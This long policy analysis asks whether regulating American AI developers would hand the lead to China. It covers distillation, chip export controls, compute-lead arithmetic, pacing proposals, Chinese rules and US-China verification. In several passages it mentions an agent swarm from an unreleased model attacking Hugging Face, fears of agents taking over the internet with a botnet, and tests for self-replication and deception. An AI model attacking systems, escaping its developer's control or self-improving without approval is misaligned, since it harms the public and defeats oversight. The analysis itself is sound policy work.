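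The number of messages is a poor guide to how much the copying helped. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in September collected about 225 times as many messages as DeepSeek's experiment had examples, but many of those messages may have been useless for training. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the likely impact of the three campaigns from February very mixed. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation gives a model an easy start in reasoning but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese developers had made genuine innovations, which American researchers recognise.

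American companies' efforts to block distillation are a rough test of how much it helps Chinese developers. If Anthropic's new defences have cut the copied data by 90–99%, and distillation is worth six months, the gap should widen considerably during 2027. But the US government tightened its chip rules at almost the same time, which could also widen the gap.

### What the export controls stop, and what gets through

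The controls cover finished chips, the machines that make them and the fast memory they need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. American rules have barred sales of the memory since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026. For the rest it depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

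Chinese companies can buy some American chips legally. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. But Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying the H200, the most powerful Nvidia chip on offer, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments. Instead, Chinese companies bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design cards, which fall just below the legal limits.

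Some Chinese developers get chips from smugglers. One network relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth. Enforcement can work. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Renting has been the largest channel for Chinese companies to get access to restricted chips. The rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to these companies but let them rent the same chips in other countries. Tencent made a deal with the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about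 300 servers they had rented there, then fly home with it.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this loophole. A week later the department restricted Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia. Tom's Hardware relays reports that Zhipu has delayed new models for lack of chips and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. These reports are early evidence that rented chips mattered, but after only a few weeks it is too soon to tell how well the rule will hold.

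Congress may go further in the annual defence bill, for which lawmakers circulated wording from four bills. One, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, Lau and colleagues report. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions, but as of 1 December the provisions were still proposals.

### Do the controls slow China or build up its chip industry?

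RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a good case that controls have slowed China without stopping it from building competitive models. A company can usually gather enough chips for one important training run, but it is much harder to find enough for a whole industry to run experiments, train many models and serve customers. The higher price of Chinese compute and Zhipu's delays fit that account. The shortage also gives developers a reason to copy other companies' models. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some chose to distil Claude "just to be fast".

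The opposing argument is that withholding American chips creates customers for Huawei. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's Ascend chips and converting its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's. Once a developer has made that switch, it has less reason to return to Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who would profit from the sales, wants to sell China more chips to keep its developers using American technology. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures, though major bottlenecks remained.

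Beijing's response to the H200 weakens Huang's argument. When Washington offered the chips, Beijing discouraged companies from buying them because it wanted to protect its own industry. It evidently wants that industry whether or not American chips are available, so looser controls would probably slow Huawei less than Huang suggests.

Huawei is also limited more by how many chips it can make than by how many it can sell. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs up to 50 quadrillion, so Huawei would need about 25 chips to match one of Nvidia's on that measure. It would need about five to match the speed at which Nvidia's chip moves data to and from memory. To make chips in those numbers, China needs machines and memory that the controls keep it from buying. Chip controls may bring Huawei more orders, but it will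 struggle to fill them as long as the controls on machines and memory hold.

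## Would regulating American developers hand the lead to China?

Because the American lead is short, supporters of the race argument do not want to risk any of it. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but did not say what kind. House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails" but called losing the American edge a threat to national security. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on a Chinese lead: "Nothing else would matter."

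Their positions are less absolute than these phrases suggest. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, relays Reuters reports that Johnson ruled out a moratorium and that Bessent thought developers should answer for what they create. Both men object mainly to slowing down. Investors have also argued against slowing down. In early 2025, DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones. Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957 (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*). David Sacks's remark that "every month counts" uses that alarm to argue against any delay.

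The argument is strongest if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose new tools let developers make ten months of ordinary progress every month, and an American developer gets them six months before a Chinese one. When the Chinese developer gets the tools, the American one will be 60 months of ordinary progress ahead. If the Chinese developer got them six months earlier instead, the American one would be that far behind. The tenfold figure is invented, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. A lead of a few months could soon matter much more than it does now.

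Whether regulation would lose that lead depends on the rule. Four policies have very different costs:

- Disclosure and audits make developers publish safety plans, report incidents and let outsiders check their work.
- A release delay lets developers keep building but makes them hold each new model back for longer.
- Limits on compute or automated research slow the growth of the models' abilities, which is what "pacing" means.
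- A full halt stops frontier development altogether.

### What disclosure and audits would cost

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that current safety demands would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. Its author, the blogger Scott Alexander, sympathises with the people making those demands. He was writing before the FRONTIER Act existed, about rules like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and he reached his figure in four steps:

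1. Two nonprofits that already test models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allows $25 million.
2. He expects OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth.
3. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests. They suggested a total ten times higher, or 1%.
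4. He adds perhaps another 1% for the next likely demands, which are outside audits and chips that report their location.

If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, a 2% increase in costs reduces that to about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02).

The estimate for staff and delay comes from informal conversations, and the extra 1% is a guess. Alexander also uses a training budget so large that almost any rule would cost little by comparison. For a developer that spent $500 million on training, a $25 million testing programme would equal 5% of that spending, though developers of that size are not the ones keeping America ahead.

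The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate from the previous section, a 16-fold compute advantage with each doubling worth 3.25 months, can turn these percentages into time. A rule that costs American developers a share f of their compute therefore shortens the lead by

lost lead = 3.25 × log₂(1 / (1 − f)) months

| Compute lost | Advantage left | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15.7 to 1 | 3 days |
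| 10% | 14.4 to 1 | 15 days |
| 20% | 12.8 to 1 | 1 month |
| 50% | 8 to 1 | 3.25 months |
| 75% | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months |

If Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten, the rules would still take only about one month off a seven-month lead. He values compute more than IFP does, since he thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. Even at the top of that range, losing 2% of compute would shorten the lead by less than a week.

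The formula leaves out the time developers spend waiting. If a company needed an auditor's signature before starting a training run, and the auditor took three weeks, the company would lose three weeks even if the audit were free. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem because its audits happen on a set schedule while the developer keeps working. An amendment that made developers wait for approval would cost far more than Alexander's 2%.

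The formula also leaves out researchers who might quit over the extra paperwork. Those who did would be more likely to join another American company than a Chinese one. Qian says AI talent still flows from China to the United States, and that Chinese researchers made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in America in 2025. Immigration policy probably threatens that supply more than safety reports do.

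If research sped up, each day of delay would mean more lost progress. At ten times the ordinary speed, a three-day delay would lose 30 days of ordinary progress. But each remaining day of the lead would also be worth ten times as much, so losing three days of a seven-month lead would still reduce it by about 1.4%.

The trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which would require roughly $3.3 trillion of additional output if the Treasury collects about 17 cents of each extra dollar of output. Even if CCIA's assumptions are right, the estimate does not measure a delay to any frontier model, so it provides very little evidence about whether auditing OpenAI would help DeepSeek.

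Some safety rules might even lengthen America's lead. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased models, and Alexander points out that a data centre secure enough to contain a rogue model can also keep out Chinese spies. Preventing an accident could also prevent the crackdown that would follow it. If a catastrophe would lead Congress to suspend development for a year, a rule that lowered the chance of that catastrophe from 4% to 2% would save an expected seven days, more than twice the three-day delay the rule caused.

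Chip sales matter far more than any of this. Alexander cites IFP projections of the compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington also allowed large exports. If the two countries' total compute followed those ratios, smuggling would shorten America's lead by 5.3 months, and the exports would shorten it by about 7.5 more. Sacks says every month counts, but he has questioned the consensus against selling AI chips abroad.

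Alexander makes an exception for rules on how businesses use AI. He expects China to accept slightly weaker models and put them into factories, drones and schools faster than America does. A law like Colorado's original AI Act could hurt America more in that contest than a safety test would, because it might discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI at all, though it would not change which country had the best model.

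### What happens if developers delay releases

ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis considers what would happen if American developers delayed new models for longer to test them. Its answer depends on "drafting", a term from cycling, where a rider saves energy by following close behind another. ChinaTalk uses it for distillation and the other ways Chinese developers borrow from American ones, such as waiting to buy training data. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes how Chinese developers buy this data and train on it once American companies' exclusive rights run out, which narrows the gap.

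If Chinese developers gain about six months by learning from American models, and American developers delay releasing their models by an extra six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from. The balance between the two countries might hardly change.

The next table shows a simplified example of such a delay, with ability measured in months of ordinary American progress and the best American model at the start of the rule set to 0. The example assumes that American research continues at its usual speed, that Chinese developers match each American model seven months after its release, and that they would be 13 months behind without any help.

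| Months since the rule began | Best unreleased American model | Best released American model | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −7 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| 19 | 19 | 13 | 6 |

For the first seven months, the race argument would seem right. Chinese developers would still be catching up with models released before the rule began, and the public gap would shrink from seven months to one. Then they would run out of new models to copy. By month 13, the public gap would be back to seven months, and the gap with America's unreleased models would have grown from seven months to 13. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that a release delay would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it.

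A much longer delay would work less well. If American developers held every model back for a year, Chinese developers working alone would stay about one month behind the released models, and customers would have little reason to pay for American ones.

Chinese developers could make more progress than the table suggests by improving on what they had already copied, picking up ideas from former employees of American companies or stealing an unreleased model. American developers would also lose sales, which help pay for chips. If the lost revenue reduced their compute by 20%, their lead would shrink by another month. ChinaTalk accepts that the companies would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

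Opponents of a delay could also argue that if Anthropic and OpenAI have already blocked most distillation of their models, slower releases would hold Chinese developers back less. But in that case the gap should grow towards 13 months anyway, and the United States would have more time to spare.

People who worry about safety raise the bigger objection, which is that delaying a release does not slow research and so would do little to prevent accidents inside a company. For example, OpenAI had not released the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

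### Amodei's plan and its limit

Amodei's September essay addresses that problem by asking developers to slow the growth of their models' abilities. He says developers could continue training, but they would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

The Hugging Face attack was one of Amodei's reasons. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for that timeline. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

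His plan has three parts. Each frontier developer would give evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first part on its own.

Amodei accepts a central premise of the race argument. In a passage that Qian quotes, he writes that the American lead over authoritarian countries limits how far democracies can slow down, and that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if democracies go past that limit. He wants an extra year or two, but most measurements put the lead at less than nine months. If he is right about the limit, the United States would have to widen its lead or reach an agreement with China to get all the time he wants.

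He therefore also wants stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The New Indian Express objects that this asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than pacing slows America. But Chinese officials are unlikely to see that combination as restraint. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert whom Qi quotes, says that American companies "want others to slow down while they keep running."

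### Limits on compute

ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that gives up half its chips loses much less than half its progress. On IFP's figures, halving American compute would shorten a seven-month lead by 3.25 months.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers will make up for scarce chips by using them more cleverly, as some people expect. Companies with more chips can run more experiments, so they should discover efficient methods at least as quickly, and methods discovered in China spread to America too.

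A limit on growth would be more dangerous than a single cut. Suppose both countries' compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, and a rule limits American growth to two and a half times a year. The American compute advantage would fall from 16 times to eight in the first year, four in the second and two in the third. The American lead would shrink by another 3.25 months each year, so a seven-month lead would last a little over two years. Congress could write an expiry date into such a rule, or adjust it as the gap changed.

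New restrictions on China could offset some of the loss. IFP estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its compute from chips rented abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the Commerce Department's November rule reduced the leading Chinese developers' compute by a quarter, the United States could give up a quarter of its own without changing the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

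Early reports suggest the rule will hurt Chinese developers. Tencent's president told analysts that the company would train its models more slowly and delay updates. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot's work, who said that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the time between the company's major models from about six months to more than a year. But the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled chips, and Mint reports that middlemen may be able to rent more in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Operators already renting out the restricted chips have until 17 February 2027 to get American permission, so the full effect will take time to appear.

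### Limits on automated research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that Congress set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. The race argument is strongest against this policy, because recursive self-improvement could make a short lead decisive and the limit would deny American developers that advantage.

Suppose the United States is first to get the tools discussed above, which make research ten times faster, but a limit keeps its developers working at the ordinary speed. For the first six months, the American lead over China does not shrink. Then a Chinese developer gets the same tools and uses them fully. It starts six months behind but gains nine months of progress on the Americans every month, so it overtakes them in about 20 days.

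China's shortage of chips would soften that result, because automated researchers need compute to run experiments. If the tools only doubled the speed of Chinese research, catching up would take another six months. The United States could also lift its limit as soon as tests showed that a Chinese model was close to the same ability. That condition would be sensible to put in the law, provided American officials could test Chinese models quickly enough, but it could fail if a Chinese developer kept its best system secret.

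Officials would also have trouble measuring research speed at home. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside a company could see the difference, but they might depend on the company for money. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and will pay it $1 billion over five years.

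The American Conservative mainly objects that pacing would lead to regulatory capture, protecting Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers. But a speed limit that applied only at the frontier would have the opposite effect, because smaller American developers could keep catching up while the leaders waited. The danger of a cartel is greater if companies set the limits themselves. Amodei's plan would need an exemption from antitrust law, and companies that meet to agree on the speed of research might be tempted to discuss prices too.

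Sacks gave a simpler reply, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." He added that the threat of product-liability suits already gives it a selfish reason to be careful. His position is consistent with the race argument, because if Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google could keep America ahead. For the same reason, Anthropic's slowdown would barely slow the frontier. And a developer that could pay for only a fraction of the damage from a catastrophe would still have too little reason to prevent one.

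### A halt by the United States alone

A halt that applied only to American developers would almost certainly lose the United States its lead. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sides with Trump against Amodei, but "gift to China" describes such a halt much better than it describes Amodei's plan. Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Even the campaign group Pause AI, which Alexander calls the most extreme organisation that wants a pause, primarily asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

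The timing would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. Under the assumptions in the table on release delays, they would finish learning from the best American model and match it after about seven months. To overtake it, they would have to rely on their own work, which is about 13 months behind. The United States could therefore halt for roughly a year before losing the lead outright, which is longer than Amodei's limit suggests.

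That one-year figure is optimistic because it relies on IFP's estimate of a 16-fold compute advantage. If the true advantage is fivefold, Chinese developers could overtake American ones after about seven and a half months. American developers would keep their chips during a halt, so they might regain the lead after restarting, unless China had used the time to automate its research.

### Which premises hold for which policy?

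The table applies the first three premises of the race argument to each policy. In every row the United States acts alone.

| Policy | Would it slow American developers? | Would Chinese developers keep up their speed? | Could it cost the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | By days, or weeks if approvals cause waiting | Yes | No |
| Release delay of six months | Not directly, though lost sales might | Probably not, with fewer new models to copy | Probably not, though the public gap would shrink for some months |
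| Halving compute once | By about three months | Probably not quite | Unlikely |
| Limiting compute growth for years | By about three months a year in the example | Less and less as they caught up | Yes, if nobody adjusted it |
| Limiting automated research | Potentially a great deal | Yes, and they could speed up once they had the same tools | Yes, soon after China had the tools |
| Full halt | Completely | For about seven months | Yes, within about a year |

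The race argument fails as an objection to disclosure and audits because they would slow American developers too little to give China the lead. It also looks weak as an objection to a moderate release delay, although that conclusion relies on thin evidence about drafting. All three of the argument's premises hold for a long halt, and they could hold for a limit on automated research that stayed in force after China had the same tools.

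The fourth premise, that losing the lead would be worse than the risks left unregulated, matters only for policies that could make America lose it. Bessent assumes this premise when he says that nothing else would matter. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot just stop while China continues, but asks in which abilities a country has to lead, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model would not obviously let a country dominate others militarily, since wars also depend on factories, energy and allies. He also asks why the United States would still be able to control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. A government that fears such a system in Chinese hands also has reason to fear an American one that nobody can control.

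People who want more caution would also weigh the risks differently from Amodei. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standards Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate" and says the company is itself racing towards superintelligence.

Qian thinks the argument over the size of the lead may never end. In Washington, several people told her America should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that officials keep finding new reasons for alarm, such as China's electricity supply or its number of engineers, even though Chinese models consistently test months behind American ones. The goal of getting further ahead could then become a permanent excuse for not regulating.

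The fear may still be justified, since a few months could matter a great deal if research speeds up. But her objection shows that anyone who accepts Amodei's limit should have to specify the minimum lead. If Congress decided that the United States must stay at least three months ahead, a seven-month lead would leave four months for safety work. Halving compute once would fit within that, and so would a limit on automated research that ended when Chinese models came within three months of American ones. Officials could change the minimum later, but they would have to do it in public and give a reason.

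## Does China regulate its developers, and could the two governments agree on limits?

Chinese companies need official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public, while American companies do not. But China's rules mostly control what models can output. They don't limit how capable a model can be, and developers can train a model of any size without a permit.

### From training to release

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to launch a new chatbot in China. Its main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online speech. The country's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, and a technical standard from 2024 take the company through four steps:

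1. It checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable.
2. It tests the model on questions covering 31 listed risks. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer, so it can't pass by refusing everything.
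3. It sends the results to the CAC's local office, which tests the model too.
4. It waits for the CAC to register the service.

Officially this is a filing, but it works like a licence because the company can't launch without it. The system was still running in 2026, when Shanghai announced three newly registered services in June and Beijing announced two in July, according to headlines beside Yicai's Chinese business report *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

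If the chatbot produces illegal content after its launch, the company must stop it, retrain the model and tell the regulator. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated material with a visible mark and another in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden mark and warn their users.

Rules on services that imitate a human personality took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC's draft from December 2025 would have required companion chatbots to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours, and hand the conversation to a person if a user threatened suicide. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for more AI research and closer monitoring of AI's risks. The amendments set a direction for officials but no specific tests for frontier developers.

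Clearance can take time. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after the Interim Measures took effect. Beijing accepted that delay even though Chinese companies were already well behind OpenAI. But Baidu could keep training its models while it waited, so the rules delayed the product more than the research.

### Dangerous words and dangerous abilities

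The 31 risks in the 2024 standard fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. A model that declined to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre could do well on these tests even if it were able to break into a bank's computers. California's SB 53 has nearly the opposite priorities, since it addresses mass casualties but not political opinions.

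China's work on technical standards has a similar emphasis. *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the country's market regulator has helped write an international guideline on generative AI. The risks it names are deepfakes and "poisoning", in which someone plants bad data to corrupt a model. Both are real problems, but neither involves a model escaping its developer's control.

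China addresses catastrophic risks mainly in voluntary documents. A government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, covers the risks of people losing control of AI and of AI helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments to test their models for safety. Nobody outside the companies can enforce those commitments, and Anthropic's pledge to pause had the same weakness.

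The most detailed Chinese framework comes from a state-backed laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, and the consultancy Concordia AI. In July 2025 they set "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, self-replication and deception, then tested Chinese and American models against them. No model crossed a red line, though most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about Kimi K3. DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the weights for anyone to download.

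The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes. It is a network of existing laboratories and universities, and no law requires developers to give it unreleased models.

China could tighten control of dangerous AI abilities faster than the United States. The CAC already decides whether a public chatbot may launch, so it could add a test for hacking or weapons abilities by changing a technical standard, while American officials would need a new statute. But the Interim Measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test of an unreleased model, so a similar attack in China would have started outside the registration system.

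### Would Beijing accept a slower pace?

Official Chinese statements support both caution and speed. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Four months later the government published its "AI Plus" plan, which set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Qian warns that Americans often mistake such plans for achievements. The target also measures how widely people use AI, so a country could meet it with models well behind the frontier.

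Some prominent Chinese scientists want limits on the technology itself. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, signed a statement in Beijing with the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others. It said no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That is close to the limit on automated research that Amodei now proposes, but Yao does not make policy.

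Beijing has been willing to accept slower progress for some purposes. It held back Baidu's chatbot to control speech and discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chip industry. But it has not held back a frontier model because of catastrophic risk.

When Americans began calling for a slowdown in September 2026, China's Foreign Ministry did not say whether China would join one. Qi reports that its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for open and inclusive development and criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Chinese state media argued that both sides of the American debate want to contain China. In Qi's article for Global Times, the trade researcher Li Yong calls the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming advantage. Another researcher, Zhou Mi, blames a zero-sum mentality,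 saying Americans expect others to treat them as they would treat others.

Chen (2026), also writing for Global Times, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes a more careful version from Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University and says that governance should not become a tool to lock in existing advantages. Chen adds that China has regulated AI while developing it, which is true of speech and labelling but much less so of catastrophic risk.

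The charge of containment fits Amodei's plan fairly well, because he openly wants to widen the American lead while slowing down. But it poorly describes other Americans, such as the AI company employees who signed the July petition *Pacing the Frontier*. They were asking for limits on their own employers, many of them in the middle of a break-in scandal unrelated to China.

The evidence suggests that China will not slow down alone. It doesn't show what China would do if the United States offered to accept the same limits, because neither government has publicly made such an offer.

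### Two governments, two accounts

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and included no inspections, and both countries had good reasons to keep such decisions in human hands even without an agreement.

The next AI talks took place in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led them, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time.

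At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). China's own statement called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue.

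The difference over where the talks belong matters more than the name. China's Commerce Ministry described the September meeting as part of the countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). If AI safety is one item in a trade negotiation, a dispute over tariffs or chips could stop the safety talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

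On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not explain who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

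Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would cover far more than the Biden agreement on nuclear weapons. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, notes that no written statement from the talks included it.

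China's account was vaguer. Its state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as saying the countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, says the Chinese Foreign Ministry's version mentioned no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation once. If one approval is enough, an AI system could choose hundreds of targets and both governments could still claim to have kept their word. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

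UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next exchange in their AI dialogue. Neither government is known to have announced that it took place, so it is uncertain whether they met the November deadline. The wider relationship was getting worse, and on 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using its new limits on rented computing power to suppress Chinese AI, according to UDN's *美政府示警大陸投資風險*.

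Trump's position is unclear. After Shenzhen, he said that both leaders wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". At the United Nations in September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. These statements are compatible if Trump objects to a world regulator but would accept a deal between two governments. Such a deal would probably have to leave enforcement to each country.

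### What an agreement could limit, and how to check it

The two governments could limit the number of advanced chips each country has, the size of training runs, or the use of AI to automate research. They could also leave development unrestricted and promise only to report accidents. Checking that each promise is kept requires different evidence.

| Method | What exists | What people have only proposed | How a country could cheat |
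|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales, customs and export-licence records | A shared register of chips in both countries | Smuggle chips or hide some of its own production |
| Inspecting data centres | Satellite images and data on power use | Visits by the other country's inspectors | Spread the work over many ordinary sites |
| Confirming training runs | Developers' private records and small-scale research | Sealed logs that inspectors can test | Train on undeclared chips |
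| Reporting incidents | An agreed US-China channel with unclear rules | Common thresholds and permanent staff | Stay silent or report late |

To estimate roughly what inspectors would be looking for, assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and that a training run lasts 100 days.

| Training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
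| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 405 megawatts |

Satellites would have a good chance of finding a 405-megawatt site, because it needs large cooling equipment and about as much power as a mid-sized power station produces. A 4-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary office data centre. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs would therefore be much easier to check.

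A chip register would not have to be perfect either. One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, which is about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. On the assumptions above, those chips would need about a year and a half to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A country would have to hide many times that number to train a competitive model quickly.

Chips could also help prove their location. A server sends a coded message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Nvidia has developed optional location software for its customers. But a smuggler could try to extract the key, and Huawei is unlikely to build an American tracking system into its chips. Each country would probably have to let inspectors count chips as they left its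 factories.

The hardest job is confirming what the chips were doing without revealing how a model works. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights during training. The developer would keep the full records, and the fingerprints would prevent it from changing them later. Inspectors would choose random segments of the run, repeat them and check that the results matched the records.

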